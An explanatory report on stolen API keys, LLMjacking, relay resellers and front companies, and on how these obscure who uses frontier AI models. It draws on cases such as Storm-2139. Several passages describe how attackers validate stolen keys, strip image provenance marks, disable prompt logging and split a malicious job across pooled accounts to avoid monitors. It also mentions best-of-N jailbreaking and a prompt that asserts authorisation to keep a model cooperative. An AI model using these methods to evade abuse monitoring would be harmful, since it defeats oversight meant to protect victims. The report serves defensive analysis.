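# Stolen accounts, resellers and front companies in access to frontier AI models

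## What does an AI developer know about who is using its model?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run their frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given time) on servers that they or a partner cloud company control. Customers use the models over the internet and do not receive copies. This leaves records of who opened an account, who paid for it and what came through it. When someone uses a model to break into a company's network or run a fraud, investigators can draw on those records for attribution, which means deciding, with a stated degree of confidence, who was responsible.

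A developer's records describe the customer, who may not be the user. People steal account credentials, buy access from resellers, disguise their location, hire strangers to pass identity checks and sign up through companies that do no business of their own. The records then attribute the activity to someone who may have had nothing to do with it. How much this weakens the evidence depends on what information the developer has.

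### One request, from sign-up to bill

Take a freelance web designer in Ohio who pays for ChatGPT by card and asks it one evening to repair a contact form.

OpenAI has a record of each customer from the time they sign up. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the customer's name, contact details, login credentials, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. If the customer had to prove their age or identity, OpenAI or a vendor working for it may hold that material too. Anthropic collects much the same information. An older version of its *Privacy Policy* lists name, email address, phone number and payment details, and in July 2026 Anthropic added a category called "Verification Data" for consumer accounts. Customers enter most of this information themselves. A working payment card is harder to invent than a name, but it can belong to someone else.

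When she presses enter, her browser also sends request metadata, the data that accompanies the text of her request. OpenAI receives her network (IP) address, the time, her time zone, browser and operating system, and identifiers for her device, and it estimates her general location from the address. This data is collected automatically, so it can contradict what she entered on the form. For example, months of traffic from another continent on an account with an Ohio billing address would be worth asking about.

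The developer also has the text of her prompt, any files she uploads and the model's reply. This text alone can identify people, since the contact form probably includes her client's name.

Last, OpenAI meters and bills usage. In its developer documentation, OpenAI groups billing information with account details, metadata and usage statistics as "system data", separate from the customer's content. A customer can pay to have her content stored in Europe, but the system data may still go elsewhere.

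### Four ways in

The designer's subscription is the simplest case, because one company holds everything. Three other routes split the records up.

If a designer writes software that calls the model, she uses the developer's API, and her software sends an API key, a secret string used to charge the use to her account. Suppose she builds a booking assistant for a dental practice with her OpenAI key. Every patient's question reaches OpenAI under her account, probably from the one server that runs the assistant. OpenAI's privacy policy does not cover content that it processes for API customers. Anthropic's policy leaves the commercial customer in charge of its own users' personal data. So only the designer or the practice can know who the patients are, and only if one of them recorded it.

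When a developer's model is sold through a cloud platform, the platform holds the customer records instead of the developer. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells access to Claude and other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS copies each model into accounts run by its own staff, and according to its *Data protection*, model providers cannot access Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and replies. AWS also runs the automated abuse checks and sends its questions to the email address on the AWS account, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. An investigator tracing a request made through Bedrock may therefore need to ask AWS rather than Anthropic. Microsoft's arrangement for OpenAI's models looked similar in February 2025, when Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, told a customer on Microsoft's forum that prompts stay inside Microsoft's cloud and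 OpenAI cannot access them.

Anthropic also sells a "Claude Platform on AWS", where it handles the retained data itself, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, so the cloud brand alone does not show who handles the data.

An aggregator is a company that buys access from several developers and sells it on through one interface with one bill. To the developer it is a business customer like the web designer, only bigger. The names of the people behind the requests stay with the aggregator, which may collect a lot about them or very little. (Relay services copy this structure with pooled accounts and without the developer's consent.)

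| Route | Who holds the customer record | What the developer can see of the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscription | The developer | Account details, device, network address, text |
| Developer's own API | The developer, for the key's owner | The owner's account and key, the address of the calling machine, and the text unless the customer has an exemption |
| Cloud platform such as Bedrock | The cloud company | Usually nothing directly |
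| Aggregator | The aggregator | The aggregator's account, plus whatever the text gives away |

### How long the records last

Developers usually keep text sent through their APIs for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets that limit for prompts and replies, and OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. Both companies keep consumer chats until the user deletes them, then clear them from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons.

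Anthropic keeps prompts and replies much longer if an automated filter flags them, for up to two years. It keeps the filter's scores for up to seven. Whether any text remains after two months can therefore depend on whether the filter flagged it in the first month.

OpenAI and Anthropic each approve some business customers for an exemption that both call zero data retention. The companies don't keep these customers' conversations, but they do keep some other records. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety filters, and according to OpenAI's *Admin and audit logs API for the API Platform*, the exemption doesn't cover logs of changes to users, projects and keys. OpenAI can withdraw the exemption from a customer if it needs to investigate severe risks, but it has promised to notify the customer in writing first, which would warn a customer that is itself the suspect.

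On Bedrock, the data AWS keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer picks. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, AWS keeps all prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them.

Anthropic has a stricter rule for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30 days' data retention on every platform that offers them. Its reason is that a single request can look harmless. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that examines each request alone and keeps no record will miss the pattern.

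Exceptions followed quickly. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that will keep monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS says this grace period ends on Bedrock on December 31, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a method that would send it a narrow safety signal without the text. These designs may catch misuse well as it happens, but they are less helpful for reconstructing an incident months later, because the developer will have a signal while the conversation stays with the customer.

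If police make a valid request, OpenAI preserves a user's data for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. The request must arrive before the data is deleted. A company that discovers a break-in six weeks later will probably find that OpenAI has deleted any unflagged API text but still has the account and payment records.

### From request to account to person to decision

Attribution from these records requires linking a request to an account, the account to the person or organisation using it, and that user to the decision to act. Developers are best placed to supply the first link, and the law relies heavily on it. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) requires a US agency to have a subpoena or similar order for non-content data and a warrant for the text. In either case, the agency must "unambiguously identify" the account.

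Investigators may have only a prompt, found on a seized computer or quoted in a chat, and no account to start from. Stanford CIS (2025), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, listed as an open question whether OpenAI can search its stored chats for a particular prompt and identify the user who wrote it, and how far back it can search. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* relays a Forbes report that US Homeland Security investigators asked OpenAI to do this in a child abuse case.

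Most official requests are for the customer record. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data, which it defines as information such as name, email address, payment information and transaction history, and 75 for content. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 and 146. Non-content requests must outnumber content requests partly because the legal bar for them is lower. Still, agencies mostly receive the part of the evidence that a false sign-up makes unreliable.

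An AI developer can be certain which account a request came from without knowing who sent it or who decided to send it. If the web designer's API key is used to request code for breaking into a hospital's server, OpenAI's log ties the request to her account. There is no real doubt about that link, since a key belongs to one account, but the log does not show that she sent the request. The dental practice, a former client or a thief may have a copy of the key. Even if the request came from the practice's receptionist, somebody still has to find out whether the receptionist acted alone or on the dentist's orders, or whether a program on the receptionist's computer went beyond its task.

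In 2024, OpenAI warned a developer that his account was producing traffic from countries the company does not serve. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July*, he wanted to comply but ran several projects on separate keys and did not know how to tell which of them the traffic came from. OpenAI had identified the right account, but even its owner could not identify the users.

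Developers can learn more about their users than the sign-up form shows, mostly from metadata. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI laboratories, which it alleges were training their own models on Claude's output. Anthropic matched the accounts to the laboratories using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of common infrastructure and, in one campaign, shared payment methods; the names on the accounts were no use. It claims high confidence in each case, but the announcement does not include the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

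### Who cannot sign up under their own name

Some people with false account records are criminals or spies. Others want a coding assistant but live in a country the developer doesn't serve, or work for a company whose ownership makes it ineligible for access.

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are not on OpenAI's published list of countries it serves. For a time, developers in China could use the API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote to them that this would end, and a spokeswoman said the company was taking "additional steps to block API traffic from regions where we do not support access" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The block was due to begin on July 9. Such a block depends on where users appear to be, so someone who appears to be in a supported country can get round it.

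Anthropic had long barred use from China, but Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued that such firms can be legally ordered to share data or help intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, and that they could use Claude's output to train competing models.

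To enforce a restriction based on ownership, a developer has to know who owns its customer and who owns that owner. A name, email address, card number and IP address do not show this. A restricted company's subsidiary in Singapore, with a local bank account, would look like any other Singaporean customer until someone checked the company register, and perhaps even after that.

A user's nationality is even harder for a developer to determine. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, both inside the United States and abroad, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone without trying to sort its users by nationality, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

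## How are paying customers' accounts and keys stolen and used?

People who can't or don't want to sign up for a frontier model can use someone else's account. If the account belongs to an API customer, they need only a copy of the key. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed against a group accused of selling access to stolen accounts, describes a key for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, as 52 randomly generated numbers and letters. Such a key is practically impossible to guess, but it works for anyone who has it, so thieves look for copies that the owners have failed to protect.

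### Where the copies come from

The simplest leak happens when a programmer types a key into her source code and then publishes the code. Thieves use tools that search code repositories for keys. Suppose the web designer puts the code of her dental booking assistant on a public site to impress a prospective client, and forgets that her OpenAI key is in it. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at her expense. Software packages in public repositories are another popular source of stolen keys, according to *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) by Sysdig, a cloud-security company that has followed these thefts since 2024.

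A key that never appears in public can still be stolen if someone breaks into the server that stores it. Websites that use a model often keep the key on their server, because the server calls the model for visitors.

Other thieves steal credentials from the owner's computer. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, hundreds of criminals used a program called Lumma Stealer to take credentials, financial data and cryptocurrency wallets. It infected more than 394,000 Windows devices between March and May 2025. Microsoft doesn't mention AI services among the losses, but the program would presumably take a saved ChatGPT password too. This kind of theft is probably the main threat to ordinary subscribers, who have no API key to leak.

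A stranger can sometimes use a model without a credential, through an exposed endpoint. An endpoint is the address where a model, or a program built on one, accepts requests. If the dental assistant answers every message without checking who sent it or limiting how many it accepts, a stranger can use it as a free chatbot. The stranger never sees the key, but OpenAI counts the stranger's messages as the designer's, as it does the patients'.

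Companies that run models on their own machines can make the same mistake. Ollama, a widely used program for running models this way, requires no password by default. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) cites a count of roughly 175,000 Ollama servers, in more than 130 countries, that anyone on the internet can reach. These servers run models that anyone can download, so a developer like OpenAI has no record of what happens on them.

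### LLMjacking

Sysdig coined "LLMjacking" in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the account owner's expense. In the case that prompted the term, described in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), attackers took credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework, then tried to reach Claude through the victim's cloud account.

Before using the credentials, the attackers tested them with a script that could check keys for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock. The script did this without asking any model to write anything. On Bedrock, it sent a deliberately invalid request, and the error that came back showed whether the credentials gave access to the model. The script also checked whether the victim was storing prompts.

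Brucato estimated what a thief could cost a victim by using Claude 2 at full capacity. AWS's starting quota allowed 500,000 tokens (word fragments) a minute. At an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, using the full quota would cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. A thief who filled the quota in four AWS regions would run up $46,080 a day. By September 2024, Sysdig had raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus.

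These are upper limits, and nobody had received such a bill in the case Brucato described. Some of Sysdig's later figures are even less reliable. Its 2025 article includes a table of monthly costs, as high as $583,200 for GPT-4, that its researchers got by asking ChatGPT.

The same article includes a snapshot of a working relay, a server that forwards buyers' requests using keys it holds. Access cost $30 for 30 days. In about four and a half days, the relay had processed 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens. The relay's own counter showed a cost of $21,868, which is too low because it priced every token as input, and developers charge more for output. Sysdig estimated $49,596 by averaging the input and output prices.

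That second figure is probably too high. The traffic averaged about 16,700 tokens per prompt, and Sysdig's averaging treats half of them as output, which would mean replies of about 6,000 words. Much of the demand for these relays comes from people who use models for role-play and sexual content. Replies that long are implausible in those chats, where most of the tokens are earlier conversation sent again with each message. The true cost was likely closer to the relay's own figure.

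Very few people may have paid the bill, whatever its total. Claude models on AWS accounted for about four-fifths of the cost recorded by the relay's counter, and the snapshot lists only one AWS key. Unless the operator had swapped keys, one customer was paying most of that cost.

By early 2025, thieves had scripts that sorted stolen keys by value. For AWS, the scripts checked whether each key still worked and recorded which Claude models it could use. For OpenAI, they checked subscription level and quota. For Azure, they checked the status of Microsoft's content filter, which matters because Microsoft lets approved customers loosen it. A thief who steals such a customer's key also gets the looser filter.

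Some thieves use the access themselves and others sell it. The buyers Sysdig described in 2024 included people whom AI services had banned and entities in sanctioned countries.

### Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images through the Azure OpenAI Service, its hosted version of OpenAI's models. After investigating, Microsoft concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In December 2024, it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Its amended complaint includes claims of computer fraud, racketeering and interference with its customers' contracts.

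Microsoft tracks the group as Storm-2139. The company's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides it into three tiers. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to others, often with several levels of service and price. Users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

A user typed a description into a simple program on his own computer, which passed it to a relay. The relay forwarded the request to Microsoft with a stolen key and sent back the image. Microsoft's system adds a mark to each image's metadata that identifies the service that made it, but the group's software could remove this mark and insert its own. Neither the account nor the image could then be traced to the user. But the relay logged prompts and saved images on a server in Virginia, so its operators had evidence about their customers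 that Microsoft lacked.

Microsoft says in its complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the group got all of the keys, and that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades in data from breaches. In its public announcement, it says that the group's members scraped exposed credentials from public sources. The two accounts differ somewhat, but both could be true of different keys.

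In February 2025, Microsoft named four people:

| Person | Alias | Where Microsoft believes they live | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Fiz | Iran | Controlled the website and code for the users' program, and held stolen keys |
| Alan Krysiak | Drago | United Kingdom | Ran a version of the relay for Azure and other companies' AI services, with stolen credentials |
| Ricky Yuen | cg-dot | Hong Kong | Adapted the relay for Google's cloud, with what appear to be stolen Google keys |
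| Phát Phùng Tấn | Asakuri | Vietnam | Ran a version of the relay for Azure and other services, with stolen credentials |

Microsoft also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, and withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois for a similar reason, but can refile them. It knew an Austrian member only by an alias. Three of the users it sued, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, didn't seem to have made anything that broke its rules, so their requests would have looked like ordinary use by a paying customer.

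The complaint credits the identifications to "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the court process for demanding records from others), but Microsoft's announcement gives more detail. The court let the company seize a website that the group depended on, and unsealed the filings in January 2025. Members then speculated and accused one another on channels that Microsoft was monitoring. One anonymous poster wrote that "fiz" had leaked his first name on two sites used by programmers, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile containing that name. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others, including Drago. Some also posted the lawyers' personal details online.

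Anonymous rivals are unreliable sources, and Microsoft has not published all the evidence linking each alias to a legal name. Still, the leads it has described did not come from the customer records of the accounts the group used. Those records would have led investigators to the companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

As of mid-2026, Microsoft's running list of its actions against cybercrime shows that the court let the company seize the group's domains, but it includes no judgment, arrest or conviction in the case. The list does include arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two other cases, so it would probably include any from this one. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), a page for tracking the suit, doesn't give an outcome either. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States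 and abroad. Its claims about the four remain allegations until a court rules on them.

### What decoy servers can show

Microsoft could study the thefts because they happened on its own servers. Outsiders often use a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to look vulnerable so that its owner can record who attacks it.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, used one that imitated badly configured AI servers. The two researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks. They recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. (Their average of 972 a day implies 36 days, so one of these numbers is loose.)

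One reported supply chain has three parts. Bots scan the internet for exposed AI servers. A second set of machines tests the servers they find, typically two to eight hours later, to check which models are available and how good the answers are. A marketplace then sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below the usual price and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

The sessions are good evidence that strangers find exposed servers quickly and test them methodically. They are much weaker evidence of the size of this business, because the 35,000 sessions came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic belonged to a different campaign, aimed at servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and this business.

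A decoy records only attempts against itself, so it also can't show what happened to real victims, how much they lost, or where the marketplace got the access it sold. An exposed Ollama server can't supply Claude or GPT, because neither runs on it. To sell those, the marketplace would need stolen keys, its own accounts, or exposed chatbots that pass requests on to a developer. Cohen and Fogel include unprotected customer-support and sales bots among the targets, but they don't say what share of the resold access came from these bots.

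Their attribution to one person is based partly on an alias in a greeting in the marketplace's administration panel, and partly on technical settings that the marketplace shares with another service. This makes it plausible that both services have the same operator, but they identify that person only by the alias, not by a legal name.

### An attack tool on a borrowed server

On June 12, 2026, Sysdig's researchers saw someone using an exposed Ollama server to run software for breaking into computers. The software uses a model to make decisions as it scans a target, looks up known weaknesses in the programs it finds, writes code to exploit them and tries to get in.

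The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Clark could read its design from the server's traffic. The operator was still adding stages during the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, and had finished them by the time the tool was used again two days later. Clark attributes all the sessions to one operator on home internet connections in India, because the tool and targets were identical.

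Clark found that the "stolen AI compute" in Sysdig's headline was a server that its owner had left open, which the operator used without a key. Every target was on a private network, either practice applications that the operator had set up or address ranges used by a training site for security testers. Using somebody else's server would be illegal whatever the operator intended, but Clark writes that the intention is unclear and that the tool could have legitimate uses.

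The instructions repeatedly told the model that the work was authorised. Clark treats this as a way to keep the model cooperative, but judging by the targets, the work against them may in fact have been authorised.

The tool asked the server for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name, although Ollama doesn't offer them. Clark infers that the operator had written it for paid services and then pointed it at a free one. The same tool would therefore run on a stolen OpenAI key with little change, and OpenAI would then have a record of the instructions under the key owner's name. The open server had no account or invoice. According to Clark, the owner of such a server will notice an open port and a busy machine, but nothing that looks like a multi-stage attack.

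### The customer who did nothing

If a thief used the designer's key to send the request about the hospital's server, OpenAI's customer record would still accurately describe a real person with a working card and perhaps years of paid bills. If OpenAI asked her for a passport and a face scan, she would pass, and suspicion of her would grow.

A customer whose key or account is stolen may find out from her bill, or when a service she runs, such as a booking assistant, stops working because the thief has used up her quota. Otherwise the provider has to tell her. On Azure, Microsoft emails a customer once it has confirmed a pattern of abuse, and typically lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends them. They can lose that chance if the abuse is severe or recurring. A thief who makes no forbidden requests and uses less than the owner normally does would trigger none of these warnings.

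Once the designer knows, she has to show that somebody else sent the requests, and the metadata helps. The log entry that Brucato published from the 2024 attack lists the victim's account, user name and key, along with an outside network address, the time, the software that sent the request and the model requested. If the designer's own software runs only on one server in Ohio, a request from a home connection in another country, sent by a program she has never installed, is good evidence in her favour. A dated public copy of her code with the key in it, or traces of a break-in on her server, would also be good evidence.

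The text of the prompts would help more, but she may not have it. The AWS log in Brucato's case leaves out prompts and replies, which AWS saves only if the customer turns on a separate setting. The relay software that Brucato identified rejects AWS keys whose owners have turned that setting on, and Security Solutions Media's *The Rise of LLMjacking* reports that some attackers turn it off. The stolen keys that stay in use longest will therefore tend to belong to customers with the fewest records. Microsoft stores Azure prompts for up to 30 days, except for customers it has allowed to turn off abuse monitoring.

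The provider, unlike any single customer, can see whether the same software is sending similar requests through several unrelated accounts. One company that claims its key was stolen might be lying, but theft is the much more likely explanation when several unconnected companies all appear to be making the same kind of forbidden image through the same relay.

The evidence about a single account will usually leave some doubt about who used it. The designer could have rented a server abroad and sent the requests herself, or given a friend the key. A public copy of the key shows that a stranger could have used it, but it doesn't rule her out. The contract may not help her either. Microsoft's customer agreement, for example, makes the customer responsible for any use that breaks its terms. She can probably convince OpenAI that her key leaked. To clear herself of a particular request, she needs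 the IP address, time and software behind it, and OpenAI may be the only one that recorded them.

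## How do relay services hide the people who buy access through them?

A relay service sells access to anyone who pays, and hides its many buyers by forwarding their requests to a developer through many accounts that it controls. A thief with one stolen key, by contrast, hides behind a single customer. Most of the trade that researchers have found serves buyers in China, where people call such a service a transfer station.

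*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on how to stop intermediaries from reading the traffic they carry, describes how a relay handles a request. The buyer's software sends the request to the relay with a key the relay issued. The relay checks the key, picks an account from its pool, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request. When the answer arrives, the relay passes it on and records how many tokens the buyer used.

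When a buyer goes through a relay service, the developer gets a valid request from an account in good standing. It never gets the buyer's own key, and it usually doesn't get the buyer's network address.

### Suppliers, pools, sellers and buyers

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) divides the trade into four layers: merchants who supply accounts and payment cards, operators who combine the accounts into pools, relays that sell access, and buyers.

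Account merchants register accounts in bulk or get them from other people. They need foreign phone numbers to receive sign-up codes, and virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. If a developer asks for a face scan, some suppliers hire strangers to do it.

A pool operator combines dozens or hundreds of these accounts, keeps each one under its usage limit and switches to another when a developer bans one. Some pools include accounts for coding tools that have a frontier model built in. The developer's customer is then the company that makes the tool, which puts another business between the developer and the buyer.

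The relay sells the access, sets prices, bills buyers and answers complaints. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who investigated the trade for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that buyers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and need neither a foreign card nor a VPN. Some buyers purchase access wholesale and resell it on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

Much of this description comes from people in the trade. Lenhard's main source was a Chinese forum thread, which Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, links to, and Qian drew partly on informal conversations. Some independent evidence supports the division of labour. The internet-security company Team Cymru studied the program that most of the relays in its survey run. According to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026), the program's public page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Fifteen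 sell access through relays, two sell AI accounts, and seven sell residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from those homes.

Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. Banning a relay's accounts leaves its suppliers and buyers in place, and a new relay can be running within hours. Lenhard adds that many operators run both a pool and a relay, so the layers are less distinct in practice.

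### Three buyers, one account

Suppose a relay service rents a server in Singapore and uses a Claude account that a student in Manila opened in their own name for a small fee. Within five minutes, the relay sends three customers' requests through that account. A programmer in Chengdu wants a bug fixed in a shopping app, a graduate student in Tehran wants help with the statistics in a thesis, and someone in Toronto wants code for breaking into a hospital's server.

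| Time | What the relay can log | What Anthropic can log |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Buyer 117, address in Chengdu, paid by Alipay, text about the shopping app | Manila student's account, server in Singapore, text about the shopping app |
| 14:04 | Buyer 240, address in Tehran, paid in cryptocurrency, text about the thesis | Manila student's account, server in Singapore, text about the thesis |
| 14:07 | Buyer 305, address in Toronto, paid in cryptocurrency, text about the hospital | Manila student's account, server in Singapore, text about the hospital |

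Anthropic has the text of all three requests, but the name it has belongs to someone who sent none of them. Only the relay operator has the information that could distinguish the three buyers.

Anthropic may well realise that the account belongs to a relay, since one student is unlikely to be working on all three problems at once. It can then close the account, but the relay will move its buyers to another account, and they may not notice.

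A pool also spreads one person's requests across accounts. If buyer 305 comes back the next day and splits the hospital job into ten steps, the relay may send each through a different account. Each step may look harmless, and each account will seem to belong to someone who asked one slightly odd question. Qian points out that developers can spot a spam network because its accounts all send similar prompts. A job deliberately split into different steps has no such pattern.

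The relay must record how much each buyer uses to charge them. According to Markovic, the newest version of the program that Team Cymru studied also has a feature for auditing prompts. Each operator decides whether to keep the text and for how long. The log may not contain anyone's name either. Buyer 305 could be using a VPN, which would make "Toronto" false as well. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found that many of these sellers ask for no personal information. An Alipay payment would probably identify a buyer more easily than the log would.

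If the relay rents its accounts from a separate pool, it knows that buyer 305 sent the request but not that the request went through the Manila account. The pool operator knows which account the request used but knows only the relay as its customer. An investigator who starts from Anthropic's log needs the pool's records to identify the relay, and the relay's records to identify buyer 305. If buyer 305 bought access from a reseller on Taobao, the investigator needs the reseller's records too.

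Obtaining any of them is difficult. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined public information about 17 relay services and found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Only one had a valid company registration in China, and four had shut down by the time the paper was written. An operator who is breaking the developer's terms, and probably Chinese rules on unregistered AI services, also has little reason to help foreign police.

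Operators do make mistakes, though. Storm-2139's relay kept its logs in Virginia, within reach of an American court.

Some intermediaries sell a funded account instead of forwarding requests. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, they take cryptocurrency without checking identity, then pay for an account with a legitimate provider on the buyer's behalf. The buyer's requests may go straight to the developer, so the network address could still help identify the buyer, but the payment record leads only to the intermediary.

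### Who the buyers are, and how many

Most buyers appear to be ordinary developers. Qian lists professors, students, tech workers, independent programmers and hobbyists, who want better models than they can get at home or can't afford the official price. Cheng describes the founder of an image-generation company with four employees in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*.

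Zhang and colleagues found researchers among the buyers. They examined the code published with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that called a model through an API, 21 used at least one relay. The team then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same relays, which led to 17 services and 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. They were probably not trying to hide a crime, since they published the relays' addresses alongside their papers.

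No one has surveyed a random sample of buyers, and a search that starts with research papers will mostly find buyers who are researchers. Still, the available descriptions of buyers agree well enough that a request from a relay is weak evidence of bad intent. Relays also help the few buyers who have something to hide, because their requests are mixed in with thousands of requests to fix bugs.

In the largest measurement of the trade, from September 2026, Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays on 457 networks in eight days of scanning data. No hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so developers can't block the trade by blocking one company's servers. The count later passed 80,000. Markovic doesn't explain the rise, which could come from new relays or more scanning.

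A relay in this count is a server, and one operator can run several. Some may not be selling anything. Qian mentions programmers who built their own relays to keep their prompts away from strangers, and Lenhard notes that plenty of companies use similar software to share their own accounts among staff. (Attackers use it too. SOCRadar, a security company, notes that Mandiant has named the older of the two main programs in Team Cymru's count as a tool of a group it tracks.)

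The count may also miss many relays, because Team Cymru's scan was probably looking for particular software. All but 58 of the first 10,867 relays counted ran one of two programs written by the same developer. Lenhard says that almost every relay he looked at runs on one of two other programs, as do 11 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found.

Team Cymru also found that more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays in one cluster in the United States, an average of about 13 per relay. Over eight days, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes, or 3.5 gigabytes each. Coding agents (programs that work through a programming task in many steps) could explain this volume, because they send the accumulated conversation and files again at each step. At 0.8 megabytes a step, a programmer would need 550 steps a day to upload that much. A heavy user could do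 that, and some of the addresses are probably offices with several users.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 58 times as much data as they downloaded. The researchers thought the volume could fit automated, large-scale querying, but they couldn't see the prompts or the answers. Coding agents also upload far more than they download, so the ratio doesn't show whether someone was collecting Claude's answers to train another model.

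Press estimates of the number of sellers are weaker evidence. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in a Beijing office building sell access to Claude, according to one occupant. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relays a South Korean newspaper's version, repeats the claim without attributing it to the occupant. It adds that tens of thousands of such sellers reportedly exist across China, but gives no source for that number.

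Okta found that a small seller called Poison Claude had left an internal status page open to anyone. The page listed 881 users, 872 of them active, but didn't define "active". The operator hadn't meant to publish these figures, so they are less likely to be inflated than numbers a seller advertises.

### Why access costs so little

In 2025, relays were selling access at 70–90% below list price, according to ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*. In May 2026, Qian found that they usually charged one yuan, about 14 cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens.

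Lenhard tracked the prices of 49 relays, and the ten cheapest had median discounts of 94–98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, about $60, or 2% of the list price. (Lenhard's conversion, "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", mixes up the currencies, since a buyer would pay 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage.) These are advertised prices, so the discount is real only if the buyer gets the advertised model and an accurate count of tokens.

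A relay can offer much of this discount without stealing anything. Anthropic sells subscriptions for a flat monthly price of up to $200, and a subscriber who uses the full allowance of the $200 plan gets far more usage than $200 would buy through the API. Suppose the allowance is worth $2,000 at API prices. A relay could divide it among ten buyers at $25 each. Each buyer would get $200 of usage for an eighth of the price, and the relay would make $50. This breaks Anthropic's terms, although Anthropic still receives the $200 subscription fee.

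Free credits can be an even cheaper source of access. Anthropic has given new API accounts $5, and in July 2026 AWS was offering new customers $100, which they could spend on Claude through Bedrock. Poison Claude says on its website that it buys accounts with such credits, adds them to its pool and charges 5–15% of the official price. Okta thinks fraudulent sign-ups probably supply the accounts. AWS holds the customer record for requests made through Bedrock.

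Okta found another seller that claimed to use the credits cloud companies and developers give to start-ups, which can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A sample answer in the seller's documentation contained an identifier typical of Google's cloud, but the answers Okta got when it tested the service did not. The seller may have changed suppliers, or the claim may have been false.

The evidence for other explanations varies a lot:

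| How a relay may cut its costs | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Splitting subscriptions | Good. The program on most of the relays that Team Cymru first confirmed can turn subscriptions into API access, according to Markovic |
| Farming free credits | Good for at least one seller, which advertises it |
| Using stolen keys | Proven for the relay in Sysdig's snapshot and alleged in detail against Storm-2139. For relays serving China, Team Cymru calls theft only a possibility |
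| Paying with stolen cards, or reversing payments later | Alleged. Lenhard lists both, and Qian says the share is hard to verify |
| Reselling unused quota and student or company discounts | Alleged, in public discussions that Qian read |
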